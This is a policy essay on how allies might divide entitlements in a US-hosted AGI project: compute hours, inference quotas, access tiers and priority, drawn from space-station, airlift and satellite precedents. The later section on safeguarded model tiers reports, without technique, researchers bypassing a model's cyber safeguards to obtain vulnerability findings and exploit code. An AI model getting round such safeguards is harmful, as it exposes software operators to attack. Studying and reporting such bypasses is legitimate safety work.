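# What an allied share of an AGI project could consist of

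## What there would be to share

An allied AGI project is a hypothetical project in which the United States and a group of friendly states would jointly pay for and supply the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. The United States would host the project, which would run mainly on its territory and under its law. The allies would contribute money, chips, engineers or electricity, and would want something in return. An ally's entitlement is what it may claim under the agreement, which has to count entitlements in some unit. The six obvious candidates are hours of computing time, a quota of the model's output, access to a particular class of model, a copy of the model, a share of the money, and an early place in the queue for new capabilities.

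### What the project would produce

The main product is a trained model. A model of the current kind is a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the function, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, repeating this for months. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Using a trained model this way is called inference. The chips use the weights to calculate an answer to a user's request, without changing the weights.

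Training and inference both need accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic involved. The computing power these chips supply is called "compute". More compute in training generally gives a more capable model. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that more compute during inference also improves a model's work on mathematics and general reasoning. So an ally with more chips can get more answers, or better ones, from the same model.

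The chips used to train a model outlast the training run. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that a leading training run then cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the part of the chips' working life that the run used up, and that the whole cluster cost roughly ten times as much. Most of what the builders paid for is therefore still there when the model is finished, and somebody has to decide who uses it.

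Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Chip time is rival because two jobs can't use the same capacity at once. Model weights are non-rival, since the host can copy them for an ally at almost no cost and still have them. Much of the difficulty in dividing an AGI project arises because the model is useless without chips, so an ally with a copy of the weights still needs chip time that someone else must give up.

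The allies could also share the project's income, which could come from selling inference, licensing the model to companies, or selling products made with the model. Money is rival too, but it is easier to divide than anything else on the list.

A successful project would also have a lead over everyone outside it. Belfield counts this among the main attractions for members, who would be the first to gain economic and strategic advantage from the technology. The value of a lead is positional, meaning it depends on having more than others, or having it sooner. The host and its allies can share a lead over outsiders, but the host's lead over its allies shrinks as they catch up. If a lead became large enough for its holder to dominate all others (a decisive strategic advantage), the question of shares would be very different.

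### Two proposals, and what exists

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental body that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would invest, hold equity (with an American majority), take profits in proportion and have the right to buy the most advanced chips. His definition of AGI is slightly stricter than the one above, because the system must also work more cheaply than human experts of any level. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be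 wrong.

Haydn Belfield, at the University of Cambridge, had earlier described a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". The American government, its allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and OpenAI would pool their money to build very large clusters and train the most advanced models on them. The clusters would be in the United States, whose government would make the decisions. The allies would hear of decisions in advance or give their opinion, but would have no vote. They would still have some leverage, because any of them could leave, and because the Netherlands makes the lithography machines, Taiwan makes the leading chips, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have spare electricity.

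Belfield sees two ways for the allies to use the finished model. Their citizens and companies could send requests to the project's machines through an API, which lets one organisation's software use another's. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights under tight security to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. His preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partner differ in what they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. He concedes that Washington may not want to share anything, in which case it would have to attempt a more expensive and difficult project alone.

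No such project exists. The nearest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, an American effort to apply AI to scientific research, which Japan joined in June 2026 as its first foreign partner. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, each country plans to invest $500 million over five years, and eleven joint teams will have access to the Department's high-performance computers and to Japan's Fugaku. In FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts*, the programme's head, Darío Gil, explained that the sums reflect the computing, data, facilities and expertise each side brings. The signed statement of intent allows visiting researchers from each country the same permissions and approvals as the host country's own. This gives them equal treatment as applicants but doesn't guarantee them a share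 of the computing time, so they would wait like everyone else when the machines are full.

Two later American initiatives use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. In October 2026 the United States and sixteen other countries, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, endorsed a declaration on it in Kyoto. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that they pledged to expand researchers' access to AI tools and computing. They set up no joint project and assigned no shares. The "Super Intelligence Force" of the same month, described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, is a task force that coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report to the president, but it does not build models.

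### Where the six units fall

The most useful existing classification comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Dennis and colleagues divide the ways of sharing AI's benefits into three types, in order of production. A state can share the resources that go into AI, such as compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to the finished systems, through applications, APIs or downloadable weights. Or it can share the financial proceeds, for instance through cash transfers, equity or a global fund.

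| Unit of entitlement | What the ally would hold | Place in the GovAI grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Compute hours | Time on the project's accelerators, one chip for one hour at a time | Resources, and in part access |
| Inference quota | A stated amount of the model's output, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Access |
| Access tier | Permission to use a particular model with particular safeguards switched on or off | Access |
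| Copy of the weights | The file itself | Access |
| Revenue | A share of income or profit, or equity that pays one | Financial proceeds |
| Priority | An agreed place in the order in which users receive a new capability | No heading of its own |

Compute appears under two headings because chips can be used in two ways. An ally with its own data and engineers could use its chip hours to train a model, which makes the hours a resource. If the host loads the project's model onto the chips, the same hours are a form of access. An agreement to provide "compute" without specifying which use leaves open most of what the ally would want to know. Dennis and colleagues make the related point that a large amount of any one resource may be worth little without the others.

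The copy of the weights also fits the GovAI classification a little awkwardly. The access category is meant for models that anyone may download, whereas an ally would more likely receive a guarded copy under licence, as in Belfield's scheme.

Priority is probably missing because Dennis and colleagues write mainly about low- and middle-income countries. Two of their three motives for sharing, economic development and technological self-determination, are broadly altruistic. A country that receives a model as assistance may be content to get it six months late, but an ally that helped pay for the model may not be. Sharing with allies fits their third motive, which is geopolitical, where a leading state shares to win cooperation it needs.

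Some things allies might be offered fall outside all six units. MacAskill's draft includes votes, the right to buy chips, and a commitment not to use AI to violate allies' sovereignty (which also extends to well-behaved countries outside the project). These could matter more to an ally than any quantity of tokens, but a say in running the project and a limit on the host's conduct are not portions of what the project makes.

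### Four questions for every unit

The units differ in whether the parties can measure them, whether one party's use reduces another's, whether the host can take them back, and whether they keep their value as models improve.

An ally can show that the host has fallen short only if it can measure what it has received. Hours, tokens and dollars can be counted directly. Priority can be measured if the agreement sets a number of days between the host's first use of a capability and the ally's, but there is no way to measure a promise of "full partnership".

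When a good is rival, the host loses the use of whatever it hands over. Each hour of computing time given to an ally is an hour less for training the next model, and Dennis and colleagues warn that moving resources away from the leading developers could slow progress at the frontier, possibly to the recipients' own loss. Copying a file for an ally leaves the host's own copy intact, but it may still reduce the host's lead, so the host may be reluctant to share non-rival goods too.

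A host will prefer to share what it can later withdraw, while an ally will prefer what it can keep. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud computing that the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. They also observe that, under some forms of access, nobody can in practice recall AI capabilities once they have spread widely. The ally has some reason for its preference, since they list coercion of recipients among the general problems of benefit sharing.

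Model weights lose value quickly. Belfield expects a decision on a new generation of cluster and model every one to two years, so a copy of today's weights could be at least two generations old in four years. The price of a token has also been falling fast, so a fixed quota of tokens that looked generous at signing may later be worth very little. Writing the entitlement as a percentage helps, because the ally's amount then grows with the project. However, a percentage does not update the weights that the ally keeps in its own vault, and access to the host's newest model would still last only as long as the host allowed it.

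### An example ally

Since no agreement exists, an invented one makes the units easier to compare. Suppose a project has one million accelerators and makes a profit of $100 billion a year, and one ally has an 8.3 percent share. One million is a reasonable round number, since Belfield thought the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to the H100, a leading NVIDIA accelerator when he wrote.

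The percentage comes from the European Space Agency's share of International Space Station resources. According to ESA, partners that supply infrastructure for the station receive in exchange a fixed share of the use of certain elements, and they may barter or sell the rights they do not use. Apart from the numbers, the station is a poor model. Belfield points out that it is a scientific project without significant military uses, which is why he looks to the F-35.

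The example ally's share comes to 83,000 accelerators running around the clock, or about 727 million compute hours a year. In money, it is $8.3 billion a year. Both figures depend on what the percentage applies to. The project will want to keep some chips for its own needs (its set-aside) before it calculates anyone's share, and the host may largely control the costs that are subtracted to calculate profit.

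The other units are harder to divide by percentage. An inference quota can be 8.3 percent of all the tokens produced, though the total depends on which model the chips are running and how much reasoning it does per request. But 8.3 percent of a weights file is useless, and a complete copy is the whole model, so a state that contributed a twelfth of the cost would get the same file as one that contributed a third. A place in the queue can't be divided either, nor can permission to use a model with a certain safeguard switched off.

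The case for compute hours is that chips are the scarce input and time on them can serve any purpose. The case for inference quotas is that an ally wants work done, so it should be promised work. Advocates of access tiers can reply that which model the ally may use, and with which safeguards, matters more than how much it may use. A copy of the weights appeals to anyone who thinks that only what an ally physically holds is safe from a change of mind in Washington. Revenue is attractive because the ally can spend it on whatever it likes, including more AI. The case for priority is that much of the value of a new capability lies in having it early. On the remaining view, none of these matters because all the value of AGI goes to whoever leads.

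## Dividing use into compute hours and inference quotas

An ally with compute hours or an inference quota would have a right to a certain amount of use each year, but would own nothing that the project makes.

The case for sharing AGI in this way is that even a very capable model runs on chips, so dividing the chips' time divides the work. The parties only have to agree who gets the machines and for how long, not what a new drug or a better battery would be worth or who deserves the credit for it. Each ally then picks its own problems. The allies also need the machines. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, American companies control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and Europe has about 5 percent.

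The partners in the International Space Station faced a similar problem. They were building an expensive facility under American leadership, contributing mostly equipment and services, and nobody could know in advance what the research done there would be worth. Article 8.3 of the 1998 *Memorandum of Understanding* between NASA and the Government of Japan contains the partners' rules for dividing the station's electricity, laboratory space and astronauts' time. Most of these rules would work for a computing cluster with small changes.

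### The station's rules, applied to a cluster

The partners first set aside what the station needs to keep running, which they call housekeeping. It includes assembling, testing and maintaining the station, and storing spare parts and food. NASA and the Government of Japan agreed to keep these demands low to leave more for research, and a panel with one member from each partner works out the needs every year and decides by consensus. On a cluster, housekeeping would certainly include chips that are under repair, running security monitoring, or being used to test new software before everyone uses it. It might also include training the next model, which could occupy most of the machine. The 1998 rules don't help settle whether it should, because the station has no equivalent task that uses most of its electricity.

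NASA gets 76.6 percent of the remaining electricity and other resources, Japan 12.8 percent, the European Space Agency 8.3 percent and Canada 2.3 percent. Russia is outside this split and, with some exceptions, keeps what its own equipment supplies. Shares aren't tied to particular equipment, so Europe could use its electricity in the Japanese laboratory if the joint plan allowed it. In a cluster, Europe would similarly get 8.3 percent of the hours on whichever chips are free, rather than particular machines, so if one building lost power, every partner would lose hours in proportion to its share.

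Laboratory space is divided under a separate rule. Japan keeps 51 percent of the research space in the laboratory it built, while NASA gets 46.7 percent and Canada 2.3 percent. Europe divides its laboratory in the same proportions. NASA and the Government of Japan describe the shares given up as compensation for the resources that other partners supply, with an allowance for NASA's work in managing the programme. An ally that brought its own data centre into an AGI project might similarly keep half of it and give up the other half in return for the model and the engineers to run it. Russia's terms would suit an ally that wanted to keep all of its own machines and trade only for what it lacked.

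Only some resources need rationing. The memorandum lists six that researchers use: power, servicing, cooling, data handling, crew time and spacewalks. At first the partners ration only power and crew time, and anyone may use the rest without an allocation. A panel can ration more of them as the partners gain experience. A cluster could start by rationing accelerator hours and leave storage, networking and ordinary processors open until queues formed. The equivalent of crew time would be the time of the project's own engineers, because an ally can't do much with even thirty thousand chips if it has nobody who knows how to run the model on them.

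Crew time on the International Space Station was so scarce that the partners divided it under a separate rule. While the station had a crew of three, NASA and Russia would each get half of the hours left after maintenance. The other partners would get shares later, when their allocations began, and Japan's would be 12.8 percent. Japan's allocation of other resources also would not begin until its laboratory was attached, tested and fitted out. An AGI project that followed this precedent would not let an ally use its share until the chips or power stations the ally had promised were working.

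Every year each partner writes a plan for how it will use its allocation five years later. If the plan stays within the allocation and doesn't conflict technically or operationally with another partner's, approval is automatic, and no committee judges whether the research is worth doing. The exception is a formal determination under Articles 9.3(a) and 9.3(b) of the intergovernmental agreement behind the memorandum, which a government can send through diplomatic channels.

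On a cluster, automatic approval would mean that an ally's job ran without the host asking what it was for. This would probably be the hardest rule to keep. A host that feared its model could help somebody design a weapon would want to inspect jobs, and the broader its grounds for refusing them, the less the ally's allocation would be worth. The five-year timetable wouldn't work either, since the project would probably have replaced both the cluster and the model by then.

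The partners' right to barter or sell their allocations, on terms they settle among themselves, would be useful on a cluster because an ally's needs are unlikely to match its contribution. A country that supplied a lot of electricity but had few AI researchers could sell compute hours to one in the opposite position. The prices in these trades would also give every ally a rough idea of what its share was worth.

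The partners split the cost of running the station as a whole by the same percentages. NASA and the Government of Japan wanted to minimize payments between partners, so a partner can cover its share by providing launches or staff. The partners also approve a ceiling on these common costs. If a partner fails to meet its obligations, the others meet to discuss what to do and may reduce its allocation. An ally in an AGI project would likewise pay 8.3 percent of the cost of electricity, repairs and staff, perhaps partly by lending engineers.

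NASA decides how to protect the International Space Station and its crew in an emergency if there is no agreed procedure and no time to reach consensus. It must explain its action to any affected partner that asks. The host of an AGI project would want at least as much authority, such as the power to halt every job if it suspected someone was stealing the model weights. An ally could reasonably accept this if the agreement defined an emergency narrowly and set a deadline for restoring access to the machines.

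### What 8.3 percent comes to

One million accelerators running all year provide 8.76 billion hours. If the project sets aside 60 percent of them, about 3.5 billion hours remain, and the example ally's 8.3 percent comes to about 291 million hours, or 33,200 chips running constantly. If the project sets aside 90 percent, the same ally has about 73 million hours, or 8,300 chips. In general:

ally's hours = 8,760 × number of chips × (1 − set-aside) × ally's share

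The station's cost rule makes a large set-aside even worse for the ally, because the ally pays 8.3 percent of the cost of running the whole facility, including the part it can't use. If the cluster costs $10 billion a year to run, the ally pays $830 million whatever the set-aside, so a large set-aside greatly raises the cost of each hour it receives.

| Set-aside | Chips left to divide | Ally's hours per year | Equivalent in chips running constantly | Ally's running cost per hour |
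|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 900,000 | 654 million | 74,700 | $1.27 |
| 60 percent | 400,000 | 291 million | 33,200 | $2.85 |
| 90 percent | 100,000 | 73 million | 8,300 | $11.42 |

For comparison, the German supercomputer JUPITER has 24,000 GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator), according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an OECD.AI article. The example ally would have more chips than JUPITER with a 60 percent set-aside, but about a third as many as JUPITER with a 90 percent set-aside.

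Whoever defines the set-aside therefore sets the value of the share. An ally that negotiated its share up from 8.3 to 10 percent would lose the entire gain if the set-aside rose from 60 to 67 percent. If the set-aside is already 90 percent, raising it by one more point reduces what the ally receives by a tenth.

Most of the disagreement would be about training. The host could argue that training the next model is a common cost because everybody benefits from the result. The OECD.AI article partly supports this. It compares training to writing a book, which costs the same large amount however many people read it, and inference to printing copies, where the cost depends on demand. Countries can share the cost of training and then each pay for the inference they want.

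If the allies will be able to use the next model on the same terms as the host, training it benefits all of them. If the host plans to keep the model to itself, the training is the host's own use and should come out of its 76.6 percent share of compute hours. One workable rule would be to count training as shared overhead only for models that the allies will receive, and to make the host return the hours if it later withholds one. This would still leave disputes over research that doesn't lead to any particular model, and over military work that the host might describe as security.

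The allies would also need some control over the total set aside. On the station, the panel that settles housekeeping decides by consensus, but a host racing to build AGI is unlikely to let a small ally block a training run. The host could more easily accept a ceiling on the set-aside that the parties could raise only by amending the agreement. The allies would need access to the cluster's usage records to check that the host was keeping to the ceiling.

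### Military equipment that allies already share

Belfield objected to the station as a model because it has little military use. But states have used similar arrangements for military transport aircraft and communications satellites.

The Strategic Airlift Capability is a group of twelve countries that together own three C-17s, large military transport aircraft, based at Pápa in Hungary. Davis's *Partner Airlift* says the fleet provides 3,165 flight hours a year, and each country's hours depend on how much money it contributed. Defence and Security, a trade publication, lists 1,000 hours for the United States, 550 for Sweden, and 45 each for Estonia and Lithuania. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Airlift Capability C-17* says the Netherlands bought 500 hours and that each country decides what to use the aircraft for. NATO's *Strategic airlift* page, updated in July 2026, still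 lists twelve members.

The airlift group's other rules are also close to the station's. Members can use their hours without consulting one another. They can also trade them, and the planners at Pápa leave gaps between flights for emergencies, according to the U.S. Air Force's *NATO forces a step closer to obtaining C-17s*. When requests compete, priority goes to those connected with NATO, EU or UN operations and those from a member involved in an armed conflict or crisis, the programme's manager told Defence and Security. An AGI project would need a similar rule, because an ally under attack would want far more than 8.3 percent of the machine for a few weeks.

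Dividing time also lets small members use a whole asset for a short period. Estonia's 45 hours are only 1.4 percent of the total, but during those hours it has a C-17 to itself. Similarly, instead of running 33,200 chips all year, the example ally could run all 400,000 chips available for sharing for about thirty days. That might be enough to train a model of its own that it could not train on its usual allocation.

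However, the airlift fleet is weak evidence about what the United States would do with AGI. Hungary registers the aircraft and crews from the member countries fly them, so the United States isn't the host. The United States also has a much larger C-17 fleet of its own and gave up very little by joining.

The American military's Wideband Global SATCOM (WGS) satellites are a closer match, because the United States operates them itself. In 2007 Australia agreed to pay for a sixth satellite. The U.S. Department of Defense and Australian Department of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding* gave Australia 10 percent of the bandwidth and 15 percent of the beams across all six satellites, not just the sixth. Australia's costs were capped at $740.9 million, about 12 percent of an estimated $6.2 billion. Its access started on a smaller scale with the first satellite in service, so it didn't have to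 wait for the sixth.

Several of the satellite terms would be useful in an AGI agreement. Australia has "assured access", meaning its capacity must be "available without significant delay and accessible for the user when and where needed". Its percentage of the main bandwidth rises from 10 percent to 14 and eventually 18 as satellites fail at the end of the system's life, so that a shrinking system doesn't leave it with an unusably small amount. If either side leaves capacity unused, the other has first claim on it, subject to the owner's approval. Australia can also keep some of its planning information confidential.

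The U.S. Department of Defense and Australian Department of Defence were much stricter than the space station partners about passing capacity on. Australia must notify the United States before giving capacity to Britain, Canada, Japan or New Zealand, and it also needs written agreement unless the capacity is for joint exercises or operations. For any other country, it always needs written agreement. A free market in AGI compute hours is therefore unlikely, and an ally should expect to need the host's approval for its customers.

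Other allies later made a similar deal. Canada, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and New Zealand formed a partnership with the United States around the ninth satellite and also receive a share of the system, according to the U.S. Space Force's *MILSATCOM and International Partners Operate Cooperatively on WGS, AEHF Programs*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they had immediate access to the satellites already in orbit. According to the Government of Canada (2012), $240 million of Canada's contribution would go to the manufacturer, Boeing, which had to place the same value of business with Canadian companies.

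The satellites show that allies will pay for a percentage of a military system that the United States controls, but not that the United States would be equally willing to share AGI. Bandwidth lets Australia communicate but doesn't help it build better satellites, whereas an ally could use compute hours to develop AI of its own. The host therefore has more reason to worry about sharing them.

### Time on American government supercomputers

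Allies have no such share of the American government's AI supercomputers. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) criticises their treatment under the Genesis Mission. The executive order that launched the mission gives American companies detailed ways to gain access to federal supercomputers, but it has only one sentence on allies, about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate". In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American.

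Sofi's main concern was AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its Pillar II covers joint work on technologies such as quantum computing, autonomous systems and military AI, all of which need a lot of computing. Without access to Genesis, Sofi argued, Britain and Australia have to build their own supercomputers, rent commercial cloud services under specially negotiated security terms, or hope for one-off permission from Washington. He considered all three options inadequate and thought the duplicated effort would hurt the United States too.

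Sofi proposes letting allied governments use cooperative research and development agreements, which companies already use. Work on agreed defence priorities would be approved in advance, officials would review exploratory research case by case, and Congress would be notified of very large allocations. This seems practical, though Sofi plays down a difficulty he mentions himself. Genesis is run by a civilian energy department, and Pillar II was never designed to cover that department's work, so the absence of AUKUS from the first agreements may reflect bureaucratic boundaries as much as a decision to exclude allies.

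Washington has since admitted Japan, which isn't a member of AUKUS, but equal treatment for Japanese applicants is much weaker than Australia's guaranteed share on the WGS satellites. Under Sofi's proposal, an ally would also have to apply for time, with no percentage reserved for it when the machines are busy.

### Specifying compute hours

If the host agreed to give an ally compute hours, the two would have to choose between a percentage and a fixed number. A fixed number is easier to plan around, but if the example cluster grew to five million chips and the set-aside stayed at 60 percent, 291 million hours would be less than 2 percent of the time available for sharing. With a percentage, the ally's hours would grow with the cluster, but they would also change whenever the set-aside did. The ally would do best with a percentage and a guaranteed minimum number of hours.

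An ally should also have a way to buy more computing. NATO gives the example of a group of countries that share a fleet of Airbus tankers. When Belgium added 1,000 flight hours to its commitment in 2023, the group ordered a tenth aircraft. An ally could similarly pay for more chips, so that nobody else's share would have to shrink.

The type of chip matters because a new chip can do as much work in an hour as an old one does in several. Suppose that half of the cluster's chips are new and work three times as fast as the rest. If the host gave the ally only old chips, the ally would receive its full 8.3 percent of the hours but only about 4 percent of the computing power. The agreement could prevent this by giving the ally 8.3 percent of each type of chip, or by converting all hours into those of a standard chip. Analysts already count in "H100 equivalents", but the conversion is imperfect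 because a newer chip's advantage depends on the job.

Training a large model also requires fast connections between chips. An ally with thousands of chips scattered over several sites could use them to answer many queries but might be unable to train a large model. If the ally wants compute hours for training, the agreement has to guarantee chips that can work together as one machine.

An agreement would also need to specify when the ally can use its hours, because a host could otherwise meet its obligation by offering only times of low demand, such as nights and public holidays. Nine NATO countries have dealt with this problem in the Strategic Airlift International Solution, under which they charter Antonov freighters. According to NATO, they can count on one aircraft at 72 hours' notice, a second at six days' and a third at nine days', while two more are subject to availability. A compute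 agreement could have similar classes, with some chips available immediately, more within a few days, and others at a lower price because the host can interrupt their use.

Finally, the ally would have to decide what information to put on the host's machines. Training a military model on an American cluster could mean sending it sonar recordings from Australian submarines, and whoever administers the cluster might be able to look at them. Sofi wants enforceable rules that keep the resulting models under the ally's control, and technical safeguards that prevent the United States from opening them on its own, though he offers no detailed design for the safeguards. He notes that recent disruptions to intelligence sharing have given Australians reason to wonder whether they would keep control of their data. An ally with this worry would use its compute hours for less sensitive work, which would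 make the hours less valuable to it.

### Specifying inference quotas

An inference quota is much simpler for the ally than compute hours. The host runs the model, and the ally's government, companies and researchers send it requests. They don't need to know anything about chips or networks, so a quota is more practical for a country with few AI engineers. Tokens are also easy to count, but a quota that specifies only the number of tokens leaves out most of what determines their value.

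An agreement on an inference quota has to identify the model. A small model usually needs far less chip time per token than a large one, so a host that owed an ally a trillion tokens could save chip time by supplying them from a small model. Naming a particular model would prevent this, but that model would soon be out of date. It would be better to promise whichever model the host's own agencies use for the same kind of work.

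An inference quota counted in tokens does not record how fast the ally receives them. Chips running a model normally process many requests together, and by combining more of them the operator can get more tokens from each chip, though every user waits longer. Slow tokens therefore cost less to supply. The delay may not matter to somebody translating an archive overnight, but many tasks consist of a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. If a model has to write a million tokens in sequence to find and fix a fault in a power network, it finishes in under an hour and a half at 200 tokens a second but takes nearly fourteen hours at 20.

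The amount of reasoning per answer also varies. Current models can write out long intermediate work before answering, which often improves the answer, and whoever runs the model can raise or lower the limit on this work. A million tokens covers two thousand answers of 500 tokens or twenty answers of 50,000. If the quota counts answers, the host can save money by letting the model reason less. If it counts tokens, including those used for reasoning, the ally can choose between many easy questions and a few hard ones. An ally interested mainly in scientific research should insist on counting tokens and on setting the reasoning limit itself.

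Confidentiality is a problem here as well. The ally can keep its databases at home, but each request reveals something about what the ally is working on. A ministry that asks a model to look for weaknesses in its country's electricity grid has to send a description of the grid to the host's machines.

### Who gains when models change

Hours and tokens also differ in who benefits from technical progress. Suppose each chip in the example cluster produces 1,000 tokens a second with the current model. The ally's 291 million hours would then yield about 1,050 trillion tokens a year, so on the day of signing, the two numbers would be equivalent.

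If the next model is better but needs five times as much chip time per token, an ally with compute hours would get 210 trillion tokens from it. An ally with a fixed quota of 1,050 trillion tokens would still be entitled to all of them, and supplying them from the new model would take about 1.45 billion hours, or 41 percent of the shareable time. No host would agree to that, so the host would restrict the quota to the old model or reserve the right to reduce it. If engineers instead doubled the tokens produced per hour, the ally with hours would get twice as much work done, while the ally with a fixed quota would gain nothing and the host would have spare chips.

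The price of a token has fallen while the amount of computing that people use for each task has risen. An ally would be unwise to bet on either trend by accepting a fixed number of tokens for ten or twenty years. A percentage of all tokens produced is safer, but the host could still supply it mostly from cheap models.

The most robust arrangement is probably a percentage of compute hours, with a right to convert them into tokens at any time at the rate the host achieves for its own work. An ally with good engineers could then use the chips directly, and one without them could leave the work to the host and still benefit when the software improved. The ally would also need the right to run the project's current model during those hours. Without that right, the example ally could have 33,200 of the world's best chips but no better model to run on them than one it could download for free.

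## Access tiers and priority in deployment

If an ally has 33,200 chips but no good model to run on them, more chips won't solve that problem. Access tiers and priority would determine which model it may use and how soon.

### Why more of a weaker model isn't enough

The argument for putting these two units first is that a large amount of a weaker model often can't replace a small amount of the best one. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

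1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95 percent. An ally with a generous quota could then make up for a mediocre model by trying repeatedly. But if the chance is one in ten million, three thousand attempts give only a 0.03 percent chance, and if the model can't do the task at all, no quota is large enough. The ally also has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. This is easy with a computer program that either runs or crashes, but testing three thousand candidate drugs would be extremely expensive.

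A weaker model is an even bigger handicap against an opponent with a better one. Suppose an ally's model can recognise 95 of the 100 flaws in the software that runs its power grid. Running it again won't reveal the other five, and an attacker with a better model needs only one of them. Timing also matters, because the ally has to repair the flaws before the attacker gets a model that can find them.

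Plenty of work doesn't need the best model. A ministry with an archive to translate, for example, would sensibly prefer unlimited use of an adequate model to a few hours with the best one. The case for tiers is strongest for very hard problems and for contests, which are also the uses that would make an ally want a share of an AGI project rather than an ordinary subscription.

### How one model becomes two tiers

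Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations search their own software for flaws before attackers do.

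Much of the difference between the two comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like a dangerous cybersecurity task. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An ally might therefore have access to the best model but be unable to use it for the job it most wants done. For example, if an engineer at an allied water company asked Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in the company's control software, the answer might come from Opus 4.8.

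A tier can have other conditions. Anthropic requires that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. An allied government might find this harder to accept than the blocked requests.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. According to its launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers has the full cyber capabilities, though OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic kept its two tiers when it updated its models that month. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

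An ally that waits for a public release doesn't necessarily get the abilities of the higher tier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it considered this class of model too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations. An ally outside Glasswing thus waited only briefly for the general abilities, but the version it received lacked the cyber abilities that Glasswing partners had.

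Tiers cost a host little to run because it doesn't have to train a separate model for each class of user. The host could switch off the cyber classifiers for allied agencies defending their own networks and leave the biological ones on. It could also move an ally to a lower tier without changing any hardware.

### The suspension of June 2026

The United States did this within three days of the launch. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that until further notice it needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and made no exception for allies.

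The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

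Lutnick gave no detailed reason. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called this a narrow bypass that did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It pointed out that the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities.

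Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including several much weaker ones. The company had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, it qualifies the case for tiers, because in this instance the restricted model gave its users nothing they couldn't have got from an older one. Anthropic still maintained that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

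On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, writing in a second letter that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*). Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

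Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the American government expanded early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing for joint research.

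| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General use worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
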